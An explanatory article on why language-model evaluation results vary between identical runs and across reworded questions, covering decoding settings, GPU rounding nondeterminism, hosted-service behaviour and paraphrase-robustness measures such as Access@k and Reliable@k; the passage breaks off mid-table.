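# Repeatability under fixed decoding settings and robustness of the measurement in language-model evaluation

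## What repeatability and robustness mean for a language-model probe

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Researchers ask such models questions to learn which facts the models can supply, how they judge a case, or which side of a political issue their answers favour. A probe is a small test of this kind, meant to reveal one property of a model. Readers of a probe's result usually want to know whether it would be the same if the question were repeated word for word or phrased differently.

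A researcher asks a toy model that replies "A" to everything whether a city should build a tram line, with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No". The model replies "A" in all 100 runs, so the researcher records 100 votes for the tram. The researcher then swaps the options to "A. No" and "B. Yes", runs the question another 100 times, and records 100 votes against. The replies within each batch agree, but the two batches contradict each other, a problem that 10,000 more runs of the first version would not have exposed.

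A researcher who records only the letter of each reply, and not the option beside it, gets 200 matching replies. The model then looks steady even when the options swap places and the same letter stands for the opposite answer. For a question about opinion, the comparison has to use the options themselves, "Yes" and "No".

### From probabilities to a recorded answer

Models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model gives a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, write the probability of token *i* as

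p(i | c) = exp(z_i(c) / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j(c) / T)

Here *c* is the context, meaning all the text so far, z_i(c) is the score of token *i* in that context, and *T* is the temperature, a number the user chooses. Their worked example has four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Candidate | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
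| Token 2 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Token 3 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Token 4 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-ranked token and a high one spreads it out, but neither changes the ranking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is token 1 in every column. Users normally request it by setting the temperature to 0. Software usually treats 0 as a special case because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

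The alternative is sampling, in which the program lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number, and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains it. At temperature 1.0, a draw of 0.70 lands on token 2, whose stretch runs from 0.637 to 0.839, but at temperature 0.5 the same draw lands on token 1. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.

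After choosing each token, the program adds it to the context and chooses the next one. Hydari and Iqbal use this to show that text can repeat exactly even when it is sampled rather than decoded greedily. If two runs start with the same model, context, decoding code and generator state, and the model computes the same scores, they produce the same first token. Their contexts and generator states then still match, so they produce the same second token, and so on to the end of the reply. On shared servers, rounding differences in the arithmetic can break the assumption that the scores are equal.

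Fixing the temperature and seed does not determine how a model's scores change when the question is reworded. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that temperature changes only how aggressively decoding explores an existing distribution, not the model's knowledge. The seed likewise acts after the model has computed its scores. Rewording the question changes the context *c* and therefore the scores themselves. Greedy decoding can also hide how fragile an answer is. With two options, it yields "A" in 100 of 100 runs whether the probability of "A" is 0.99 or 0.51, but at 0.51 a very small shift in the scores is enough to reverse the answer.

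An answer parser is the rule or program that turns a model's reply into a recorded answer. A crude parser that takes the first capital "A" or "B" it finds would wrongly record "A strong case exists for option B" as "A", and would repeat the error on every rerun.

Everything so far describes a behavioural probe, in which researchers ask a model questions and read its replies. An activation probe instead uses the model's activations, the long list of numbers that represents each token position while the model computes its scores. Researchers train a small classifier to predict some property from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that language researchers have often reserved the word "probe" for this narrower use. When the classifier reads only the activations on the prompt, nothing is sampled, so temperature and seed don't affect the result.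 The layer, the token position and the classifier's trained weights replace them among the things to hold fixed.

### What a decoding contract contains

A decoding contract is the full list of what a researcher holds fixed when rerunning a probe. The phrase has no standard definition, but methodologists have drawn up lists that can serve as one. One of the fuller lists is in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026), a book chapter on using language models to label political texts. The contract below draws on that list and adds a separate line for the parser, which the chapter's disclosure table lacks.

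| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, with any further training or compression of the weights |
| Prompt | The full text, including background instructions, worked examples, option order and the required reply format |
| Temperature and sampling limits | The temperature, plus top-k (sample only from the *k* most probable tokens) and top-p (sample only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*) |
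| Seed | The starting number, or a note that the service accepts none |
| Token limit | The maximum length of a reply |
| Software | Library versions, service settings and date of access |
| Hardware | Type and number of processors, or the name of the hosted service |
| Answer parser | The rule or code, including what it does with refusals and unreadable replies |

Some of these lines seem minor but can affect the results. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that the models behind names containing "latest" change without notice, so two runs under the same name may use different models. The token limit matters for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because a low limit can cut the reply off before any answer appears.

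Researchers also cannot always fix every setting in the contract. The behavioural probe in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) includes repeated scans of nine models that offer no control over temperature. A contract for such a model can only record that the temperature could not be set, and researchers must then estimate repeatability as a rate from many runs.

### Defining the two properties

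Write the recorded answer as

Y(model, contract, formulation, run)

A formulation is one particular wording and layout of a question. Strictly, the contract already includes the exact prompt and the model version. The notation shows them separately because studies vary them on purpose, so "contract" inside the brackets means only the remaining items on the list.

Repeatability is the agreement among values of Y when the model, the contract and the formulation stay the same and only the run changes. Robustness is the agreement among values of Y when the model and the contract stay the same and the formulation varies among admissible alternatives, which differ only in features that should not affect the answer. A simple measure of either is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. In the tram example, each batch of 100 runs contains 4,950 pairs, all of which agree. Pairing every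 run of one batch with every run of the other gives 10,000 pairs, none of which agree.

A model can also have poor repeatability but be robust to the order of the options. Suppose another model, sampled at a high temperature with a fresh seed for every run, picks "Yes" 70% of the time regardless of option order. Two runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, whether the options are in the same order or in different orders.

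A researcher who saw only the second figure might well blame the option order for all the disagreement. A repeat control, a rerun of the unchanged prompt, guards against that mistake. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, makes the same recommendation for language technology in general: first measure the variation under identical conditions, then under changed ones, and take the difference as the effect of the change. (With many questions, wordings and runs, the same idea grows into a formal split of the variance.)

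Researchers have to judge which formulations are admissible from the question itself, before looking at the answers. Swapping "Yes" and "No" on the page is admissible for the tram question, but replacing "build a tram line" with "waste money on a tram line" is not. Translation and an added instruction to reason step by step are harder to classify. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) asks for paraphrases, reorderings and irrelevant additions that researchers specify in advance, and also requires the measurement to respond when the relevant information changes. A measurement that never changes is uninformative, which is the problem with a record full of the letter "A". *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) treats a model's prediction as a distribution over equivalent formulations, so the answer to any one wording is a single draw from that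 distribution, even if the model gives the same answer each time that wording is repeated.

### How other vocabularies divide the ground

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long had a similar pair of terms, repeatability and reproducibility. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines both as measurement precision, meaning how closely repeated values agree, but under different conditions. Under a *repeatability condition of measurement* (entry 2.20), the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same, and the measurements are repeated over a short period. A reproducibility condition includes different locations, operators and measuring systems. A condition counts as a repeatability condition only with respect to a specified set, and a specification of reproducibility should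 list, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

Belz applied these definitions to language technology. A measurement takes a property, an object, a time and a set of conditions, and returns a value. Repeatability is the precision of the values when every condition is the same across measurements, and reproducibility is their precision when at least one condition differs. One of Belz's examples is an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, which staff weighed several times, with different scales, before and after a cleaning treatment. In a probe, the model corresponds to the neck ring, and the contract and formulation correspond to the conditions of weighing.

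The metrology terms fit language-model probes well but not exactly. First, reproducibility in ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology* (VIM) is wider than robustness, since it also covers another laboratory running the same prompt on other hardware. Second, metrologists usually express precision through standard deviations and similar figures, which don't apply to an answer of "A" or "B". The draft fourth edition of the VIM, which went to ballot in April 2026, adds a chapter on such "nominal properties", with an entry for the uncertainty of an examination but none for its repeatability.

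Writers on language models have not agreed on terminology. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera distinguish three terms by what stays constant. Replicability means that the same data, code and model yield the same results, and they would accept a matching distribution of results instead of identical output. Robustness means that the same data yield similar findings under other reasonable choices of model, version or prompt. Reproducibility means that the same model yields similar findings on new data. They add that some disciplines swap the definitions of reproducibility and replicability.

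Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) use the terms more as metrologists do in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, a study of questions about bird flu. They define repeatability as similarity of meaning across answers to one prompt, and reproducibility as similarity across five reworded versions. Those versions ask for different styles of reasoning, such as starting from a prior belief and updating it, so it is debatable whether all five count as the same question. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reverses the meaning of reproducibility again, using it for reruns with nothing altered. Robustness there covers changes of starting topic, language, model and even temperature, which belongs to the decoding contract.

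| Source | Same model and prompt, run again | Same model, prompt changed | Meaning of "reproducibility" |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCGM | Repeatability | Reproducibility | Precision when operators, places or instruments differ |
| Dalla Pria and colleagues | Repeatability | Reproducibility | Similar meaning across reworded prompts |
| Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | Replicability | Robustness | Similar findings on new data |
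| *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* | Reproducibility | Robustness | Agreement between unaltered reruns |

The most serious conflict is over "reproducibility", because readers cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone changed the prompt. "Robustness" is safer but still needs care, because a finding can be robust in Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's sense if it holds when the model changes, even if nobody has reworded the question.

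### Reliability and validity

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes with tests, distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is the consistency of scores, whether people take the same test twice (the counterpart of repeatability) or take two versions meant to be equivalent (the counterpart of robustness). Validity is whether the score supports the conclusion someone draws from it about the construct, which is the property the test is supposed to measure, such as knowledge of a fact or a political leaning. Scores can be consistent without being valid. *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation* (2021) draws on metrology to explain that repeating a measurement cannot reveal a bias in the method itself. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) accordingly checks stability separately from correctness, which it judges against annotated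 answers. Changing the wording can reveal a bias only if the chosen wordings include one that exposes it. For example, a model that picks "Yes" whenever "Yes" is on offer would back the tram in either option order and under any number of polite paraphrases. It would pass both consistency checks, yet it would also agree that the city should never build a tram.

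## What fixed decoding settings guarantee, and when identical runs still differ

A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 and "No" a probability of 0.49 answers "Yes" in all 100 greedy runs, just as it would if "Yes" had a probability of 0.99. Sampling at temperature 1, with a fresh seed for each run, returns "Yes" about 51 times and "No" about 49. The model's probabilities are the same under greedy decoding and sampling, so the lack of spread in the greedy runs comes from the decoder.

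### How much 100 identical runs can show

If 100 independent draws all came out "Yes", a researcher could be 95% confident that the model picks "Yes" at least 97% of the time. Greedy runs are not independent draws. As long as the computation repeats exactly, the first run settles what the other 99 will return, so all 100 carry the information of one. The usual standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), comes to 0 for the greedy runs and 0.05 for the sampled ones. Only the 0.05 measures uncertainty about how the model divides its probability. (Some services also return the token probabilities, in which case a single run is enough to see the near-tie.)

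A fixed seed has the same effect on a sampled answer. If a seed's first draw is 0.64, which is above 0.51, every run that starts from that seed returns "No", the less probable answer. A seed whose first draw is below 0.51 would give 100 "Yes" replies in 100 runs. Changing the seed between runs brings back the 51–49 split at temperature 1, but it has no effect under greedy decoding, which uses no random draws. Readers therefore need to know the temperature to interpret a report of zero variance across 20 seeds.

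A seed also fixes only where the random sequence starts, so a program that resumes partway through a task needs its position in that sequence as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, showed this in a simulated task that involved no language model and whose software tools failed at random. They saved the task at 24 intermediate states and restored each one five times with the same seed. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they departed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would therefore have missed the fault. The original run had already used part of the random sequence, while the copies restarted it from the beginning. Once the researchers restored the position as well,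 every copy matched the original run.

### Why temperature 0 can still give different text

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, but its output often still differs between runs. The differences start with how computers add numbers.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use, in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125, and anything less than halfway there rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. FP32,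 a 32-bit format, keeps more digits and gives the same total in both orders here, although other sums can still differ.

Every score a model computes involves sums of thousands of products. Graphics processors (GPUs) save time by splitting a long sum into parts, computing the parts simultaneously and adding the results. The program that carries out each such operation, called a kernel, determines how the sum is split.

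*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes varying output mainly to changes in batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number depends on traffic. Kernels often split their sums differently for small batches, which would otherwise leave part of the GPU idle. The same prompt can therefore go through one order of additions at a busy moment and another at a quiet one, even though no information passes between the requests. The article argues that a popular explanation, that the GPU adds partial totals in the unpredictable order in which they finish, is mostly wrong. The kernels that a model normally uses to generate text do not add partial totals this way, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

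Identical runs can also differ between GPU types because software libraries choose different kernels for them. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues add in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) that the GPUs' specialised matrix units follow undocumented rounding rules that change from one generation to the next.

Most of these differences don't change which token is chosen, because the top token usually leads by a wide margin. They can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case that Yuan and colleagues examined, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap moved by almost six percentage points, more than enough to reverse the 0.51–0.49 example. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the model computed every later score from different text.

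Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens on an ordinary server. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per reply. There were 80 distinct replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

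Those 8 replies can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so at least 72 came from later splits among the other 992. The 992–8 division also does not estimate the model's probabilities for the two phrases, because it depends on which batch sizes happened to occur during the test. Different traffic could have divided the replies differently.

### How large the effect is on benchmark scores

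Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy across these configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. FP16 is a 16-bit format that keeps more significant digits than BF16.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
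|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so an early difference can grow over more text. Test size also matters, since each problem in a set of 30 is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the first model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, even though over 90% of its replies diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

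Sampling doesn't remove the variation between configurations, but averaging over multiple runs reduces it. For the same DeepSeek model in BF16 on AIME'24, the standard deviation of the mean score across six configurations was 1.72 points with 16 sampled runs and 0.37 with 64. In FP32, it was higher with 64 runs, at 0.74, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small size of the test. With 64 runs, ordinary sampling noise probably matters more than rounding.

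### What the fixes cover and what they cost

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by making kernels batch-invariant, so that the order of additions for one request does not depend on how many other requests share the batch. It rewrote the three model operations that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens). The new attention kernel, for example, splits a long text into pieces of fixed size, whereas the usual method chooses the number of pieces to suit the current load. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

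These kernels made inference slower. Matrix multiplication lost about 20% of its performance. In a test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model on one GPU, the total time rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, soon built on the same kernels.

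Batch-invariant kernels do not ensure identical results across GPU types. Yuan and colleagues tried to reduce that problem with LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits but does the arithmetic in FP32. This makes the rounding differences so small that they rarely change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged. Some differences remain, however. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications through LayerCast on three GPU types, and none gave identical bits on all three.

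Their own system, ReproFuse, sets the order of additions from the matrix dimensions alone and uses only operations with fully specified rounding. With it, all seven multiplications matched on all three GPU types, and whole models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast. ReproFuse covers the layers where most of the arithmetic happens, but attention and normalisation still run on other code. Cooper and colleagues also describe a rival system, LLM-42, which generates text with ordinary fast kernels, periodically checks it against a fixed computation and rolls back if the two differ. LLM-42 works only within one GPU type.

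Runs can also differ because the prompt changed, which no kernel can prevent. Llama-3.2's chat template, the standard text that software wraps around a user's message, inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when a set of runs spanned two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts gave diverging outputs that would otherwise have matched. The effect looked just like a hardware difference until they fixed the date. The prompt line of a decoding contract therefore has to include whatever the template adds.

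### Controlled machines and hosted services

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave some of the earlier systematic evidence that identical runs can differ, in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models on hosted services, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. When the researchers ran the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. This suggests that the serving software caused the variation, although they could only speculate about what the commercial services were doing.

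Running a model locally helps, but a successful rerun can still make its output seem more repeatable than it is. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three Polish-language models at six levels of compression on tasks that required calling software tools. In a preliminary check on one short task, greedy decoding gave identical output both times the model was loaded. In the main test, some pairs of tasks sent a model exactly the same prompt at different points in the run, and only 100 of 180 pairs gave identical raw output. Yet when Prejzner later reran 80 task attempts, all 80 came out exactly as before, even with a different graphics driver.

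Prejzner suggests that the output may depend on a prompt's position in the run. If so, rerunning a script from top to bottom will never reveal the problem, because every prompt stays in the same position. Shuffling the prompts, or scattering repeats of the same prompt through the run, could reveal it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced 34 of 34 calls bit for bit on a server they controlled, but 0 of 4 on a hosted service. The contrast is suggestive, but the hosted calls ran at temperature 1.0 with a seed that the provider promised only to try to honour, so they do not test greedy decoding. Four comparisons are also very few, since a service that reproduced half of its calls would still fail four times in a row about 6% of the time. The service may have discarded the seed without notice, and its replies included no identifier that would have helped rule this out.

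Some services reject or ignore decoding settings. The counting test in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* covers 205 models, of which 33 offer no control over temperature. The 27 OpenAI models among them reject the setting. Some of the Anthropic models and one Google model accept it and then ignore it, which is worse for a researcher because no error reveals the problem. A further 25 models do not accept a seed.

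Even a service that applies temperature 0 may not give repeatable results. In the test, a model counts the identical items in a sequence, and its boundary is the length beyond which exact answers are no longer the majority. Ten models each repeated the scan for this boundary five more times. Nine had no temperature control, and their boundaries had standard deviations of 0.7% to 6.0% of the original value. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature 0, and its five boundaries were 370, 424, 407, 370 and 370, a standard deviation of 7.2%. Its five scans gave the same outcome, right or wrong, at 83% of the lengths they shared, compared with about 87% expected from independent draws.

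Setting the temperature to 0 did not make this service deterministic. One model and five scans are too few to conclude that temperature 0 makes answers less stable, especially as the ten models differ in many other ways.

The name of a model can be as unreliable as its settings. The same work tested a reseller that offered several Claude models, and eight of the advertised names gave nearly identical answers, including the same mistakes at the same lengths. The operator later confirmed that all eight names referred to the same model.

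### Identical text, identical answers and identical scores

"The runs gave the same result" can mean that the text, the recorded answers or the total score matched. Identical text gives identical answers if the parser is fixed, and identical answers to every question give an identical score. But runs can have the same score with different answers, or the same answers with different text.

How much a model's text varies between runs is a poor guide to how much its answers vary. Atil and colleagues measured the two separately. One of their tasks asks which edit of a band's or film's name is humorous. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's text varied across ten runs on all 250 questions, but it chose the same option every time on 95.2% of them. On college mathematics, the text again varied on every question, and the answer stayed the same on only 50% of them.

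Refusal verdicts also change much less often than the text of the responses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes, some of them disguised with lookalike letters. They used greedy decoding on a single GPU type in their own computing cluster. When they reran a condition, only 12–58% of the responses were identical byte for byte, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed for just 1.0–4.3%. They attribute the differences to the make-up of the batches. The verdicts came from another language model, reached through a hosted service at temperature 0, so some of the changes in verdict may have come from the judge.

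The main score in that study is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. If four verdicts in 100 flip, two in each direction, the refusal rate stays the same. The flips in the study largely cancelled in this way. According to the supplement, the score moved by at most 0.010 in a repeat, but the main text gives a range of 0.01 to 0.06. The wider range fits the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.61, 0.59 and 0.55 on the same disguised requests in three separate jobs.

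In the counting test, five scans of GPT-5.2 gave the same outcome at only 39% of the lengths they shared, yet all five boundaries fell between 152 and 159. Each boundary depends on many replies, so individual errors tend to average out. A researcher can rely on a boundary of roughly 150 for this model but cannot predict its reply at a length of, say, 148.

Equal scores are the weakest evidence of the three. Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WinDOM*, trained a small model to click on the part of a screen that an instruction describes. They reran one version three times on different H100 GPUs with greedy decoding. Each time, it scored 278 out of 510 on one benchmark, with the same breakdown by category, and 852 out of 1,530 on another. They call the evaluation bit-deterministic. The scores are consistent with that but don't prove it, because a click that moves by a few pixels inside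 the right box earns the same mark. Gains on some items can also offset losses on others. For example, two runs can each score 70 out of 100 but have the same result, right or wrong, on only 40 items. Every GPU was an H100, so the reruns don't show whether another type would give the same scores.

Some scoring rules hide differences completely. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's simulated task, the program retried failed tool calls until they succeeded, so the final grade was the same in all 24 states even where the sequence of failures had diverged.

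The kind of agreement a study needs depends on what it reports. Average accuracy can stay almost unchanged when many flips cancel out, but a flip rate includes every flip. A researcher who rewords the requests in a test like Zhang and colleagues' should expect 1.0–4.3% of verdicts to change even if the new wording has no effect.

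## Changing the wording of the question

Rewording a question without changing its meaning, for example from "What is the capital of France?" to "Which city is France's capital?", can change the model's answer when two answers are nearly tied.

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording a question turns a correct answer into a wrong one or the reverse. They gave more than twenty models reworded questions from six benchmarks, and reran some questions unchanged as a control. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

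### Producing rewordings that keep the meaning

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the candidate rewordings and was always instructed to keep the meaning. Some instructions were to change the structure, such as by reordering clauses or turning a question into a statement. Others were to use a particular tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive.

The researchers then filtered the candidates in three steps. First, they discarded any candidate that shared more than 80% of its words with the original, because near-copies are of little use for measuring the effect of wording. Next, they used two other models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, to judge whether the request was unchanged. Finally, they used a small model trained to detect whether one text follows from another, and kept only candidates that scored above 0.75 in both directions. Checking both directions helps to catch rewordings that add or drop a condition,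 since a more specific text can imply a more general one but not the reverse.

The comparison included only questions with at least five usable formulations. This left between 106 (MATH-500) and 902 (GSM8K) questions per benchmark, with a median of 7 to 10 formulations per question.

Five people checked 1,072 pairs of formulations from three of the benchmarks and marked whether the two "ask the exact same thing". Their verdicts matched the software's on 96.9–98.0% of pairs. These percentages measure how often people agreed with the software, not how often two people would agree.

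### Accessibility, Access@k and Reliable@k

Faghih and colleagues define the accessibility of a question as the probability that a model answers it correctly when someone picks the wording at random:

A_q = Pr_{f ~ D_q}[Y(M, c, f) = 1]

Here *q* is the underlying question, and *f* is one formulation of it, drawn from the distribution D_q of reasonable formulations. *M* is the model, and *c* is everything the researchers hold fixed, which corresponds to the decoding contract without the wording of the question. *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers estimate A_q as the share of tested formulations that the model answers correctly, so 6 correct answers out of 8 give an estimate of 0.75.

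Two further measures describe what happens over *k* attempts, each with a new wording picked at random. Access@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and Reliable@k is the probability that all of them do:

Access@k = E_q[1 − (1 − A_q)^k]

Reliable@k = E_q[A_q^k]

E_q is the average over all questions. One attempt fails with probability 1 − A_q, so all *k* fail with probability (1 − A_q)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − A_q)^k.

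Two toy models can both answer 60% of randomly worded questions correctly in different ways. One gets 60% of the questions right under every wording and the rest wrong under every wording. The other gets every question right under 60% of its wordings.

| Toy model | Mean accessibility | Reliable@5 | Access@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of questions, under every wording | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Every question, under 60% of wordings | 0.60 | 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 | 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99 |

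A programmer who can test each answer and retry with another wording would prefer the model in the lower row, while a company whose customers phrase things differently and cannot check the reply would prefer the one in the upper row. Repeating a benchmark in its original wording would not help either of them choose, because both models would score about 60% every time.

When few wordings are tested, plugging the estimated A_q into these formulas overstates reliability. Suppose a model gets 5 of 7 wordings right. The formula gives (5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.19 for five successes, but it allows the same wording to be drawn more than once. Faghih and colleagues instead count sets of five different wordings. Only one of the 21 possible sets consists entirely of successes, so their estimate is 1/21 ≈ 0.05.

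Mean accessibility differed by at most 2 percentage points in 118 pairs of models. In 62 of these pairs, one model was ahead on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. Arithmetic partly explains these reversals. Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the mean accessibility, so when two models have the same mean, a lead on one of these measures requires an equal deficit on the other. The size of the gaps is more informative. Both gaps exceeded 2 points in 11 pairs, and in 8 of those both were statistically significant. In the most extreme case, on MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B scored 10.0 points higher than LLaMA-3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5, with almost identical means.

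### How many results depend on the wording

The table below gives the median across models for each benchmark, in per cent. Each column's median is calculated separately, so the columns do not subtract exactly.

| Benchmark | Correct in the original wording | Correct in every wording | Correct in at least one wording | Correct in some wordings but not all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
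| TruthfulQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 23.6 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
| BFCL | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |

On TruthfulQA, the typical model answers about half the questions correctly in their original wording, but it answers fewer than a fifth correctly in all their wordings. For the median model, the result on the original wording differed from the result on most other wordings for 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions. A researcher studying a model's individual errors would draw the wrong conclusions from those questions.

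The last column depends on how many wordings the researchers tried, because trying more can only add to the questions with mixed results. Some of the mixed results also come from run-to-run variation rather than wording. When Faghih and colleagues reran four GSM8K tests under greedy decoding with nothing changed, 1.2–2.3% of the individual results flipped. This changed the estimated accessibility of 5.5–11.6% of the questions, because each question has about seven formulations and a single flip alters the estimate.

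### Rewording compared with rerunning

To separate the two causes, the researchers gave four models 402 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, each worded in seven ways. They sampled five answers to each wording at temperature 0.7, so they could compare how often two answers differed in correctness under the same wording and under different wordings.

Rewording the question increased disagreement between a model's answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, for example, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

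Faulty rewordings cannot explain this gap if the human check is reasonably accurate. People disagreed with the software on 2.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs they checked. If 2.0% of the rewordings changed the meaning, at most 4% of pairs of rewordings would include a faulty one. Even if the answers disagreed in every such pair, at least 13.2 of the 17.2 percentage points would remain, which is twice the rate for reruns.

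The exception among the 12 combinations was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which answered only about 1% of questions correctly. Two answers can differ in correctness only if one of them is right, and at most about 2% of pairs could meet that condition, so almost no effect of wording could be detected.

The result was similar under greedy decoding. Repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for different wordings. This comparison is rougher, because the repeats came from a separate sample of questions and only three models. A 256-token limit on GSM8K replies may also have increased the disagreement between repeats, in which case the true gap between repeating and rewording a question would be larger.

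Rewording a question therefore makes the model more likely to succeed on at least one attempt but less likely to succeed on every attempt. With five attempts per question, using five wordings instead of five samples of one wording raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A researcher who only resamples one prompt will underestimate what the model can do and overestimate how reliably it does so.

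A measure of correctness misses some changed answers, though. If a model says that the capital of France is Lyon under one wording and Marseille under another, it is wrong both times and the accessibility stays at 0. A flip rate calculated from the answers themselves would record the change. Questions of opinion need that kind of measure because they have no correct answer.

### When the format changes but the answer does not

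Rewording a prompt can also change the layout of a reply without changing the answer. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a format that lets other programs read named fields, and give the category, a short supporting quotation and a list of three telling phrases. The researchers wrote one base prompt and three rewordings, and ran each three times at temperature 0.2. The next table shows the two models that had the largest format failures while keeping their categories fairly stable.

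| Model | Prompt | Replies with readable JSON | Same category as under the base prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 98.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewording 1 | 31.2% | 94.1% |
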